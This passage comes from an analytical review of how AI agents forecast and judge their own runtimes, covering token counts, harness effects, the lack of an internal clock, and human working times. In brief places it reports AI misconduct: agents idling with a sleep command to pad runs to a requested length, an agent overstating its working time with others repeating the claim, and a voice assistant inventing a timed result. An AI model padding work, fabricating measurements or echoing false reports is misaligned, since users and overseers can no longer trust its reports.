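The forecast could instead combine the correct writing speed with too much time for tools and delays. At that speed, 30,000 tokens take just over 6 minutes, which would leave about 49 minutes of the forecast for tools and delays instead of 6. It's also possible that the model never calculates a runtime from its expected tokens. It might estimate tokens by listing the steps of the task and estimate time from what people have written about similar work, in which case the two estimates need not agree.

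None of these studies asked the same model to forecast both its runtime and its token use on the same tasks, so the idea that models underestimate their own speed remains a hypothesis. The closest evidence comes from GPT-5, which overestimated its runtime on Garikaparthi's six tasks with tools and underestimated its token use on software repairs in Bai and colleagues' study. But the tasks differed, and most of the tokens in the software repairs were ones the model read, which affect runtime less than the ones it writes.

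Researchers could test this directly by asking an agent to forecast how many tokens it will write, how many tools it will call, how long those calls will take and how long the whole run will last. Comparing each forecast with the actual run would show which ones are wrong.

### When agents stop

How long a run takes depends partly on the model's habits. Opus 4.8's ProgramBench runs averaged 85 minutes and GPT-5.5's averaged 17.5, but Opus 4.8 passed only slightly more of the hidden tests, 65.1% compared with 60.5%. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko caution that the difference reflects the model, harness and provider together. Writing speed alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold gap, since even instant writing would make the 18.5-minute example only about three times faster.

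Opus 5 likewise ran about three times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, but this time the longer runs scored much higher, 96.8% compared with 82.0%. Runtime alone doesn't show whether an agent with a short run worked efficiently or stopped too early.

Models also differ in how much work they do to reach the same result. On the same SWE-bench tasks, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on average. Bai and colleagues looked separately at 230 tasks that every model solved and 100 that every model failed. The models ranked in much the same order by token use in both groups, which suggests that the differences come from the models themselves rather than from some models taking on harder problems.

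Failure tends to make runs longer, though how much longer depends on the model. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million extra tokens on tasks that every model failed, compared with tasks that every model solved, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million extra. This is probably because agents don't recognise early enough that they are stuck. Lin and colleagues found that, in runs that eventually failed, models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

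Telling an agent how long to work can also change when it stops. In AgentTime's main experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on each task for three different lengths of time. When they asked for 16 times as long, Fable 5.1 worked 1.9 times as long, Sol worked 5.0 times as long and Astra worked 12.1 times as long. Fable 5.1 adjusted its working time more on open-ended work. On one optimisation problem, it stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes.

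Despite the extra time, scores were the same at the longest request as at the shortest on nearly two thirds of tasks. They were higher at the longest on about a quarter. On many tasks, an agent can therefore run for very different lengths of time and get the same score. A forecaster cannot tell from the task description when the agent will stop.

Some of the added runtime was idle. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the requested time was nearly up or had passed. Runtime measured by an outside timer includes this idle time.

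### How the harness changes runtime

The same model can take longer in one harness than in another. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and Codex on 18 exam questions and 16 tasks that required tools, with up to three requested durations for each. Across 98 matched pairs of runs, the model took a median of 1.7 times as long in Codex, and the Codex run was longer in 84 pairs.

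On the exam questions, Fable 5.1 took longer in Codex mainly because it wrote more. It produced a median of 1.6 times as many tokens as in Claude Code, at the same speed of about 80 a second. Its answers were no more accurate, with 43 of 54 correct in Codex and 48 in Claude Code. The time gap could be larger on tasks with tools. On three tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for 4 or 5 minutes of work. Fable 5.1 took 9 to 13 minutes in Claude Code and 21 to 51 in Codex.

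All of these runs included a request to work for a set time, so the factor of 1.7 may not apply when no time is requested. The Codex runs also went through OpenRouter, while the Claude Code runs did not. The equal writing speeds suggest that OpenRouter didn't slow the model down, but it may have affected the runs in other ways.

Astra's results make it harder to attribute the other model's longer runs to Codex itself. Astra normally runs in Codex, and it took a median of 1.07 times as long when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko moved it to Claude Code. Both models therefore ran longer in the harness they don't normally use, which was also the one connected through OpenRouter. The experiment cannot fully separate the effects of the particular harness, the model's unfamiliarity with it, and the different connection.

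Whatever its cause, this difference means that a correction to a model's forecasts may not work as well in another harness. The earlier Fable 5 gave nearly the same forecasts in both harnesses. If Fable 5.1 does too, a correction that works well in Claude Code would give forecasts that are too short by a typical factor of 1.7 in Codex.

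## What a model can know about its own past runs

An experienced developer can estimate how long a bug will take to fix by remembering how long similar ones took, but a language model normally can't do this for its own work. It doesn't sense time passing while it writes, it usually starts each session without any memory of earlier ones, and its pretraining ended before it had done any tasks.

### No clock and no memory between sessions

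The models in these studies are transformers, networks that keep track of the order of tokens but not of when each one arrived. They process the 500th token the same way whether it comes five seconds or five minutes after the first. They also don't keep track of the time spent waiting for a tool. In a blog post on coding agents' estimates, Monperrus gives the example of a two-minute start-up and a two-hour scan, which are both "one tool call" to the agent.

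A model also does nothing between messages. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) calls this the standby state. If a user replies after three hours, the model reads the reply straight after its own last message and can learn about the gap only from a time cue in the text.

According to Garikaparthi, a model can learn from its training text how long tasks take people, and a prompt can give it the current time. But it has no access to its own writing speed or to the time that has passed since it started writing.

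A model without a clock may still give a time when asked for one. In April 2026, Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year* covered an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive responded to a viral video. In the video, a user asks ChatGPT's voice mode to time him running a mile, and it makes up a result. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI acknowledges ChatGPT voice model cannot track time* (2026) quotes Altman calling this "a known issue" that might take another year to fix. The developer Willison (2026) points out that the voice mode ran on a GPT-4o-era model, much older and weaker than OpenAI's best. But without a timer, a stronger model couldn't have measured the run either, and could at best have admitted this.

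A clock tool helps only if the model uses it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5.1, running in Codex, to work on a chemistry question for 75 seconds. It reasoned for ten minutes before first checking a clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. They found that Fable 5.1 tended to count the requested time from its first look at the clock, as if its earlier reasoning had taken no time.

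A record of past runs could partly make up for the missing clock, but a model doesn't normally have such a record. Its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, stay fixed while people use it, and each run adds text only to its own session. A model may fix thousands of bugs in separate sessions in one day and start the next session with no record of that work. Some harnesses save notes for later sessions, but these help with time estimates only if they include how long the work took.

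### What training on tasks leaves behind

In the later stage of its training, a model attempts many tasks, which is the closest it comes to work experience. A program grades each attempt and training adjusts the model's weights accordingly, so the effects of one attempt mix with those of many others. The model might develop a habit, such as running the tests before finishing, but it keeps no record of the individual attempts or how long they took.

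A model can learn about time from a training attempt only if the attempt's duration changes the grade or shows up in the text. If the grade depends only on whether the code works, and the text contains no time cues, the attempt leads to the same adjustment to the weights whether it took 4 minutes or 40.

One way duration could affect the grade is through time limits on commands. Suppose an agent keeps giving a test suite 30 seconds when it needs two minutes. The commands fail and the agent gets lower grades, so training should make longer limits more likely. The model would then have learned something about how long test suites take, though it might not use this when a user asks how long a whole job will take.

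Durations also appear in the timestamps and timing lines that tools produce. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that models learn typical tool times from these, but this may not happen automatically. Developers often train a model only on the text it wrote itself and not on tool output, so reading that a test took 2.34 seconds doesn't directly teach it to predict such numbers.

Even if a model learned how long tools typically take, it might still misjudge its own writing speed, because that speed can change after training. Garikaparthi notes that some providers offer the same model at more than one speed.

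GPT-6 Astra keeps closely to a requested duration, which may be a trained habit, but it forecasts its own runtimes poorly. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko hypothesize that this control over runtime comes from training that emphasizes instructions about duration. Such training could teach a model to check the clock and keep working until the time is up, without teaching it how long any task takes when nobody sets a duration.

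### Estimates after the work is done

Asking a model how long a finished run took is a good way to test this explanation. After the run, the model no longer has to guess how much work the task involved, at least if it can see everything it did. If it sensed time, it would then answer accurately without any time cues, but if it infers time from text, its answer would be only as accurate as the text allows.

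Garikaparthi asked the models how long each of the 68 short tasks had taken, straight after they finished it and without giving them any timing information. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for responses that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for responses that took 19. OLMo3-7B estimated 30 seconds for responses that took 27, which Garikaparthi considers a coincidence. GPT-5 was more accurate than it had been before the tasks, when its median forecast was about six times too long. GPT-4o was somewhat less accurate than it had been beforehand.

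Garikaparthi concludes that the models have no sense of their own processing time, because their estimates don't correlate with it. The evidence for that is weak. The only correlation in this part of the paper is −0.06, for OLMo3-7B. The paper gives the same figure for this model's forecasts, so it may not describe the retrospective estimates.

The models may also have lacked information that was available in principle. The prompt contained the task, the model's response and the question. GPT-5 reasons before it responds, and OpenAI hides that reasoning, so GPT-5 probably couldn't see much of the text it had spent time generating. That would make it harder to estimate how long the task had taken.

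The estimates became erratic on the six tasks with tools. GPT-5's answers ranged from 0.4 to 28 times the actual runtime, implying half a minute to half an hour for runs that all took about a minute. Retrospective estimates were clearly worse than forecasts only for GPT-4o, although the paper describes them as worse without limiting the claim to that model. GPT-5 was typically off by a factor of about 7 after the runs and about 9 before them.

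GPT-4o's four longest runs lasted about ten minutes each, but it estimated that they took roughly 6 to 31 seconds, or 1% to 5% of the actual time. If it was shown only its final response from each run, as the published prompt suggests, it had no indication that it had been stuck for ten minutes.

Garikaparthi also had the models complete both tasks in each of the 26 hard pairs and then asked which had taken longer. No model did meaningfully better than when it had predicted the answer beforehand. This is only weak evidence that the models learned nothing about time while working. The two runtimes were similar in 19 of the pairs, so even a model that judged time sensibly from the length of its responses would have got many of those wrong.

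### Removing the time cues

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran a more informative test that gradually took information away from the agents. They used 23 AgentTime tasks: ten reproductions of published research, ten GPQA Diamond science questions and three command-line jobs. For each task, they took the agent's finished run and asked "How long did it take you to complete this task?" under five conditions, collecting two answers in each.

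| Condition | What the agent could see | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A copy of the finished session | The usual tools and one that returns the elapsed time |
| Native | A copy of the finished session | The usual tools |
| Context-only | A copy of the finished session | None |
| Replay | A transcript rebuilt from the session's log, including the reasoning | None |
| Scrubbed | The rebuilt transcript without timestamps, other time cues or the encrypted reasoning | None |

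With the elapsed-time tool, the agents' answers were almost exact. They were about as accurate in Replay as in Native, so losing the tools and the original session made little difference. Accuracy dropped sharply only in the Scrubbed condition.

| Agent | Deviation before scrubbing | Deviation after scrubbing | After scrubbing, without the science questions | After scrubbing, science questions only |
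|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.07 | 5.38 | 1.7 | about 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 1.0 | about 2.6 | 1.4 | about 6 |
| Fable 5.1 | about 1.4 | about 2.6 | 2.0 | about 4 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming that every task counts equally. The pre-scrubbing values for Astra and Fable 5.1 are calculated from the paper's statement that their deviations grew 2.5-fold and 1.9-fold.

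The drop in accuracy fits the idea that agents infer elapsed time from text instead of sensing it. But scrubbing removed the agents' reasoning as well as the time cues, which probably matters most for the science questions, where agents spend most of their time reasoning. Without that reasoning, the transcript contains little more than a question and a short answer that could have taken ten seconds or ten minutes. No condition removed only the time cues, so the experiment can't show how much of Sol's large error comes from losing them.

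The paper is also inconsistent about whether the science runs had a requested duration. Its methods describe runs without one, but its introduction attributes most of the increase to short questions "padded to the requested time". If some agents did pad their runs, part of the time they had to estimate was idle, and a scrubbed transcript would show little sign of it.

In the Scrubbed condition, 29 of Astra's 46 first replies contained no number, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had to ask again for a best estimate. Fable 5.1 gave no number eight times. Sol always gave one, but its estimates were the least accurate.

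Even after scrubbing, all three agents' estimates on the 13 tasks with tools were typically within a factor of 2. Their forecasts across the full benchmark missed by factors of 2.6 to 3.8. The comparison is rough because the sets of tasks differ, but it suggests that agents can reasonably estimate how long completed work took from a description of it, without a clock. The missing clock therefore probably doesn't explain all of the forecast error. The agents must have some idea of how long typical steps take. They could have learned this from tool logs in later training or from what people have written about running software, or the scrubbing may have missed some cues.

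### Where agents find the time

In ordinary use, agents have plenty of time cues. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found at least one kind of cue in every transcript they examined, and many agents searched their own transcripts for clock readings. Some tools print how long they took. File listings, build logs and version histories contain dates and times, so an agent that lists its files near the start of a run and again near the end can subtract one time from the other.

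Transcripts also contain the agent's guesses, such as a remark that a step should take about ten minutes. An agent that reads the transcript later could mistake such a guess for a measurement.

Guesses can also spread between agents. An earlier round of the AgentTime project examined AI Village, where several agents have worked together on computer tasks since April 2025. After an agent acknowledged another's time estimate, its next estimate was within 2 minutes of that figure, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. In one incident, an agent claimed to have worked for "80+ minutes" when it had worked for 74. A second agent confirmed the claim within 25 seconds, and a third soon adopted it.

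The AI Village agents tracked time very accurately when they could see timestamps. The project also found that the typical gap between estimated and actual time more than doubled in 6,070 logged pauses, when agents chose to stay idle. The published account is brief and doesn't give the method behind this figure. The result is plausible, though, because an idle agent writes nothing, so a one-minute pause and a one-hour pause leave the same text unless something records the time.

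While an agent is working, the amount of text in its transcript is a clue to how much time has passed. In a preliminary study of 200 runs per harness, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko counted the visible events in each transcript and compared the count with the runtime on logarithmic scales.

| Correlation with runtime | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Number of visible events | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| The agent's retrospective estimate | 0.86 | 0.48 |

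The number of events correlated slightly more strongly with runtime than the agents' estimates did. The agents may be judging little more than the transcript's length. The project's first write-up reported that their estimates still had a correlation of 0.4 with runtime after controlling for transcript length, which would mean that they also use other information. The later paper states only that the correlations don't settle whether they do.

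Even when the number of events correlates highly with a run's duration, converting that number into minutes requires knowing how many seconds an event usually takes. A researcher can calculate this from 200 timed runs, but an agent that sees only its own transcript can't, unless the transcript includes time cues.

### From tokens to seconds

Wang and colleagues propose that models use tokens as units of time and infer elapsed time from the amount of text. They call this the Token-Time Hypothesis. The time a model takes to write a text is the number of tokens, *N*, multiplied by the seconds per token, *s*.

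Wang and colleagues expect *s* to be fairly stable for text the model writes but not for text it receives. A user may think for minutes before typing one line, or paste several pages in a second.

To test the idea, Wang and colleagues showed six open models 300 pairs of chatbot responses and asked which response in each pair had taken longer to generate. The two responses differed greatly in length, and the prompt stated that one model had written them all at a constant speed. In some versions, the researchers added token counts or timestamps. They sometimes altered the timestamps so that the shorter response had taken longer and was therefore the right answer.

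| Models | Text only | Text and token counts | Timestamps that contradict length | Contradictory timestamps and token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two small models (7–8 billion parameters) | 67–80% | 93–99% | 27–48% | 13–16% |
| Two large models (70–72 billion) | 84–91% | 99.9% | 74–83% | 40–49% |
| Two reasoning models (32 and 70 billion) | 88–92% | 100% | 98–99% | 94–99% |

The smaller models mostly chose the longer response even when the timestamps showed it had taken less time, especially when they could also see the token counts. The reasoning models nearly always followed the timestamps.

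Wang and colleagues conclude that models can perceive the passage of time, but the experiment shows only that they associate longer text with longer durations and that some can read a clock. If two responses have the same *s*, it cancels out when their times are compared:

$$\frac{T_A}{T_B} = \frac{N_A \times s}{N_B \times s} = \frac{N_A}{N_B}$$

A model can therefore get every pair right without any information about how long a token takes. The experiment also didn't require models to estimate durations in seconds or make judgements about their own writing. It is closer to Garikaparthi's test with random pairs, where models also did very well, than to a runtime forecast.

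Two further experiments tested how the models behave under time pressure. When a user claimed to be in a hurry, the models shortened their answers by an average of 5.5% to 10.6%, depending on the set of questions. Wang and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to the user's time, though they also discuss whether the models may simply associate being quick with being brief.

In the other experiment, a game called BombRush, models had to find a bomb before a countdown ended. Each token they wrote used up a fixed amount of simulated time, and the game showed the remaining seconds at every step. Some models wrote less as time ran down, but they were responding to a clock in the prompt, which they don't have when they forecast how long a normal run will take.

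### Signals of length inside the model

If models use tokens as a rough measure of time, it matters whether they can tell how many tokens they are about to write. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues looked for this information in models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes each token. They trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict how many tokens of the response remained. A probe this simple can do little calculation, so if it succeeds, the hidden states already contain the information in an easily readable form.

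The main tests used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Before Llama-3.1-8B began answering a grade-school maths problem, the probe predicted the answer's length with an average error of 42 tokens, compared with 59 for always guessing the median length. When Merzouk and colleagues generated ten answers to each problem, the lengths of answers to the same problem varied by about 35 tokens, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. Simple features of the prompt, such as its length and wording, accounted for about half of the probe's advantage over guessing the median.

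The signal usually becomes more accurate as the model writes. On the same maths problems, a probe that read the hidden state at every token had an average error of 37 tokens, compared with 44 for counting down from the initial prediction. Reading the state at every token was clearly better in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

The predicted length can also rise mid-response. When another model, Qwen3-4B, wrote "Wait" to reconsider its answer, the prediction rose by an average of 73 tokens, while it fell slightly at other, comparable points. The prediction may have risen because the model was about to do more work, or because the probe had learned to react to the word itself. The experiment covers only 55 occurrences and doesn't show which explanation is right.

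Merzouk and colleagues then altered Llama's hidden states along the direction they had found with the probe. Depending on the size and sign of the change, the average answer ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 normally. This shows that the change can affect length, but not that the model uses the signal when its hidden states are left unaltered. They also didn't test whether changes in a random direction would have a similar effect.

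*LARFT* (2026), a study of how well models follow instructions about length, used probes to separate a plan for the response from a count of what the model has already written. It reports that probes can read the running count from the second layer onwards. An early count isn't surprising, since transformers receive information about token order.

A model may carry information internally about how much it will write without using it in a time estimate. Merzouk and colleagues' probes predicted the length of Olmo-3-7B's responses with about 30% less error than a constant guess on all five sets of ordinary questions. Yet the forecasts that Garikaparthi collected from OLMo3-7B had no detectable relation to runtime, even though runtime on a single chip without tools depends mostly on response length. The two studies used different tasks and settings, so the comparison is suggestive but not exact.

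These results come from short responses. Merzouk and colleagues excluded any response that reached 1,024 tokens, which removed about a third of Llama's responses on the hardest reasoning set. The signal also appeared in a single check on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, but there are no comparable tests on the models in AgentTime.

Even with a perfect count of the remaining tokens, a model would need its generation speed to estimate the time in seconds. A model computes its hidden states from its weights and the text so far. Apart from tiny rounding differences, the same text produces the same states on a fast chip and a slow one, so no probe could find the generation speed in those states unless the text revealed it.

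For an agent, the signal also covers only a small part of the run. In the 18.5-minute example, the agent writes 60,000 tokens over 50 responses, or about 1,200 per response. An exact prediction of the first response's length, combined with the agent's writing speed, would account for 15 seconds of the run. The rest would depend on later tool calls and their results.

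## Human working times as a source of the estimates

A model with no clock and no record of its past runs still estimates how long a task will take it when asked. The most common explanation is that it draws on human working times. Project plans, tickets and forum posts in the training text record how long work took people, or how long they expected it to take, and almost everything written about software before about 2022 describes human work. A model can learn from this text that a new payment page takes a team two weeks. When a user asks how long the model itself would need to build one, it may give the same figure without adjusting it for its own speed.

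Coding agents' plans fit the explanation that models base their estimates on human working times. Agents often divide a feature into phases of several days each and then build the whole thing in minutes. Phases of that length suit people, who stop for the night and have other work to do. But a model could write a plan in human units just because plans usually look like that, and it might still give a different answer if asked directly about its own runtime.

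### Changing who does the task

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether models simply repeat human durations by changing a few words in the question. In 4,100 fresh sessions without tools, they asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". If the models did this, their answers for "you" and for the professional would be about the same.

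| Comparison | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a skilled human professional, divided by the model's own time | about 4 | about 3 |
| Change when "finish" and "complete" trade places | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| Change when "a human expert" replaces "a skilled human professional" | 1.03 | 0.97 |

The models' estimates for a person and for themselves differ by far more than rewording changes them, so phrasing doesn't explain the gap. Both models gave slightly shorter estimates for themselves than for a frontier AI agent, but that difference may mean little, since swapping one verb moved the estimates by about 10%. When the question is about "you", the models give roughly the time they would give for an AI agent, even though their explanations of those estimates never mention being one.

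The factors of three and four are averages over very different tasks. On short tasks, neither model estimated that it would be faster than a person, while on long ones they estimated that they would be about ten times faster. An extreme case was rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua. Fable 5 estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person, while Sol estimated 240 minutes for itself and 250,000 for a person. Both human estimates equal about two years of full-time work, which is about 500 times Fable 5's estimate for itself and 1,000 times Sol's.

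The models therefore adjust the human figure, at least on long tasks, so copying can't fully explain their estimates. The adjustment also varies by task. On OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer through its screen, both models predicted that human experts would do better than agents. The models must have some information about which work suits AI systems, which could come from text about earlier systems.

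The models may still be copying human times on short tasks, where they gave themselves and a person about the same time. The same two models also overestimated their runtimes the most on these tasks. A model that adjusts for its speed only on big jobs would produce this pattern. Rounding could also contribute. In the earlier round of the project, the typical runtimes in Fable 5's two quickest groups of tasks were about 0.3 and 0.5 minutes. If a model allows a person two minutes and tends to answer in whole minutes, it can't easily give itself 30 seconds.

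The models' explanations for their estimates depended on who was doing the task. For a person, they occasionally named the individual who first wrote the program. Their estimates of human time for well-known software may therefore come from the project's history, which would help explain the enormous numbers for LuaJIT. For themselves, they listed the technical steps. These steps don't show where the estimate came from, because each one still needs a duration, which could be based on human working times. The models' explanations also don't necessarily describe how they arrived at a number.

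The LuaJIT forecasts offer slight evidence that models may use human units, since 480 minutes is an eight-hour working day and 240 is half of one. Two round numbers prove nothing, but researchers could check whether models' forecasts cluster at the lengths people use for planning. According to *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research*, a blog post on estimates in software projects, developers favour 1, 2, 4 and 7 hours.

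### How well models estimate human time

When a model estimates its own working time from human working times, any mistake it makes about the human times carries over. The best evidence on such mistakes comes from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), which used tickets from open-source projects in JIRA, a task-tracking program. The tickets included the developers' own estimates and the time they later recorded. The study gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and descriptions of 1,000 tasks and asked it to give only a number of hours for each.

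| Estimates from | Rank correlation with recorded time | Correlation on log scales |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten tasks with their recorded times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic describes Claude as only slightly worse than the developers, which is fair for the rank correlation. The gap on log scales is considerable, with the developers' estimates accounting for about 45% of the variation in recorded time and Claude's for about 21%. The comparison is uneven, though. The developers knew the code and had seen how long similar tasks took. Their estimates may also have influenced the hours they later recorded, which would make the estimates look more accurate than they were. But Claude may have seen some of these public tickets in training.

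Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and it was more prone to overestimating overall. Some narrowing of the range of estimates is sensible, because a forecaster with little information does best by staying close to the typical value. If its estimates have a correlation of 0.46 with the actual times, it minimizes its squared error on log scales when its forecasts only about double for tasks that take 25 times as long. The overall tendency to overestimate is harder to justify, since caution alone shouldn't raise the typical estimate.

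Anthropic also checked whether Claude's estimates of human working time depended on how the prompt described the worker. Across 1,800 conversations, estimates from different versions of the prompt had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. The estimates are evidently fairly stable, but they could still be wrong.

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses in newer models. They asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 how many minutes an expert would need for software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and security competition problems from Cybench. The prompts included reference points for tasks of different difficulty. On SWE-bench Verified, both models gave estimates in a narrow range that barely separated the longer tasks. On Cybench, they put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the time needed.

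The Cybench result probably overstates the models' error. Liu and colleagues compared the estimates with first-solve times, the time until the first competitor solved each problem. The first person to solve a problem is usually faster than a typical expert, so a correct estimate of a typical expert's time would still be too high by this measure.

The models were only a baseline in this study. BRIDGE itself infers human time from which AI models succeed at a task, without reading the task. It gives each task a difficulty score based on the pattern of successes and failures, then uses tasks with known human times to convert scores into minutes. Each extra point of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time. On Cybench, 92.3% of its estimates were between half and twice the first-solve time. Human time was therefore fairly predictable on these problems, and chance alone does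 not explain the two models' errors. However, BRIDGE used the results of many models' attempts, which may contain information that a task description lacks.

Models may estimate better when they can see the finished work. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), GPT-5 estimated engineers' working times from summaries of coding sessions that included the code changes. METR compared 34 of these estimates with those of its own staff. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of 2 to 3 of the staff's, with a correlation of 0.83 on log scales, and were mostly longer. METR suggests several reasons for the longer estimates, including that staff members specialize in their work and so are quicker than a general engineer, and that GPT-5 tended to count work as successful when a user simply left the session.

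The correlation of 0.83, though much higher than Claude's 0.46, measures agreement with people's estimates rather than with recorded times. *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* criticizes this way of scoring models. The criticism applies to METR's check and to BRIDGE's comparison on SWE-bench Verified, where the human times are experts' estimates, but not to the JIRA study, which had recorded times.

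GPT-5 seems to estimate people's working times more accurately than its own. Its forecasts of its own times on Garikaparthi's short tasks were typically about six times too long. The comparison is loose, because those tasks took seconds and GPT-5 made the forecasts before doing them.

### People usually err in the other direction

If models learned their estimates from people, they might make people's mistakes, the best known of which is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people's predictions were too optimistic for a variety of academic and other tasks. *Backward planning*, a study of whether people predict better when they plan a task from end to beginning, cites later evidence of the same bias in personal, academic and work-related tasks. People underestimate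 even when they know that similar past tasks took longer.

People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, a bias called the planning fallacy. The agents in AgentTime mostly overestimated their own runtimes, so they don't reproduce this bias, whatever else they may take from human text.

Training text might not pass on people's optimism about how long their own tasks will take. Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimate their own completion times but not other people's. A language model is closer to an observer, since it learns about everyone's work from the outside. Training text also contains recollections of how long things took, and these needn't be optimistic. Many of them give calendar time rather than working time. A developer who writes that a bug took three days may have spent six hours on it, with meetings and other jobs in between, so a model that learns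 the three-day figure has one far above the working time.

For software tasks, public records contain many more estimates than actual times. *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* lists two datasets, of 10,000 and 62,000 rows, that pair task descriptions with actual times. Two others, of 37,000 and 23,000 rows, give estimates mostly in story points, a unit of effort that each team defines for itself. Only a handful of their rows include the actual time. A model trained mainly on such records would learn more about what developers expected than about how long the work took.

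Developers' estimates are fairly accurate. The same post reports that, for tasks of a few hours, 33% of human estimates are accurate, 66% are within a factor of two and 95% are within a factor of four. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, these figures correspond to a deviation of about 1.8. Fable 5.1, the most accurate agent in AgentTime, had a deviation of 2.6 on its own runtimes. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but inaccurate human estimates alone are unlikely to explain errors as large as the agents'.

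### Human estimates and machine speed

Inherited human estimates lead to overestimation only if the model works much faster than the people who made them. Let *E* be the human figure that a model starts from, *H* the time a person actually takes, *R* the model's runtime, and *k* the factor by which the model shortens the human figure for itself. Then

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{R} = \frac{E}{H} \times \frac{H}{R} \times \frac{1}{k}$$

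Suppose a developer expects a job to take 60 minutes and it takes 90. If a model repeats the 60-minute estimate (*k* = 1) and also needs 90 minutes, it has underestimated, with a ratio of 0.67. If it needs only 10 minutes, its forecast is six times the actual time. Because the developer's estimate was too low, a model that copies it overestimates only if it works more than 1.5 times as fast as the developer. A model that needs 10 minutes and divides the developer's estimate by 4 would forecast 15 minutes, which is still 1.5 times the actual time.

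The wording experiment gives rough values for *k* of about 4 for Fable 5 and 3 for Sol. In the earlier round of the project, Fable 5's forecasts were about 3 times its runtime and Sol's were about 7 times. If the tasks in both were similar, multiplying the ratios puts Fable 5's estimate of a person's working time at about 12 times its own runtime, and Sol's at about 21 times.

The models' estimates of human time could be right, in which case the models work 12 and 21 times as fast as people but assume they are only 4 and 3 times as fast. Or those estimates could be too long, and the adjustment for speed could be about right. Deciding between these explanations requires recorded human times for the same tasks. Models tended to overestimate human times in the JIRA study, on Cybench and in METR's check, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. But each of those overestimates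 is modest or has another possible cause, and METR's time-horizon work found that agents typically finish tasks several times faster than people do. Models therefore probably both overestimate human times and underestimate their own speed.

Buehler and colleagues found that people misjudge how long tasks will take because they imagine how a plan will unfold instead of consulting their past experience. Models asked about their own time also list the steps of a plan, and they have no past experience to consult. Listing steps tends to leave out mistakes and repeated work, which would help explain why models forecast too few tokens. Their time forecasts can still be too high if they also assign each step the time a human would need.

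The wording experiment tested only Fable 5 and Sol, so it's unknown how Fable 5.1 or Astra, whose forecasts are much less biased, would adjust a figure for human working time.

A more direct test would compare a model's forecasts with both human times and its own runtimes on the same tasks. If the forecasts increased with human time among tasks with equal runtimes, that would be strong evidence that human durations shape them. SWE-bench Verified would suit this test because expert estimates of how long its tasks take people are only weakly related to how many tokens agents use.

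## The delay between the end of pretraining data and a model's release

Besides how long people take to do tasks, a model's training text describes what AI systems can do and how quickly. A model could base its estimates on those descriptions, but they stop at the pretraining cutoff. The public gets the model months later and may then use it for a year or more.

### Why the data ends early

A developer first has to collect and clean text. Anthropic (2026) removes duplicates and filters the data as part of this step. Pretraining comes next and usually takes weeks or months for the largest models. The developer then trains the model on tasks and conversations and tests whether it is safe to release. Anthropic tests, for example, whether a model could help someone make biological weapons and whether it tries to leave a restricted computer environment.

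METR needs about 1,000 runs to measure one model's time horizon. In theory these take about a day, but in practice the measurement takes at least one to two weeks, because the software breaks, some tasks need fixing, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

Models with the same cutoff can be released at different times. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the data for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all ended in January 2026. The systems-analysis.ru wiki page *Anthropic's large language models* lists their release dates as April 16, May 28 and June 9, so the delay grew from about two and a half months to more than four.

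A model's knowledge keeps ageing after release because its weights stay fixed. In September 2026, Anthropic still offered Haiku 4.5, whose reliable knowledge ended in February 2025, about a year and a half earlier. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promises not to retire the model of that name before September 1, 2027, when its newest training data will be 14 months old.

### Cutoffs and release dates

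Developers use two kinds of cutoff date. A training-data cutoff is the date of the latest text used to train the model. A reliable-knowledge cutoff is the date up to which, in Anthropic's words, a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Haiku 4.5 has training data up to July 2025, five months after its reliable-knowledge cutoff.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Kind of cutoff | Release | Release lag |
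|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | Unspecified | May 22, 2025 | 4 months |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | Unspecified | August 5, 2025 | 12 months |
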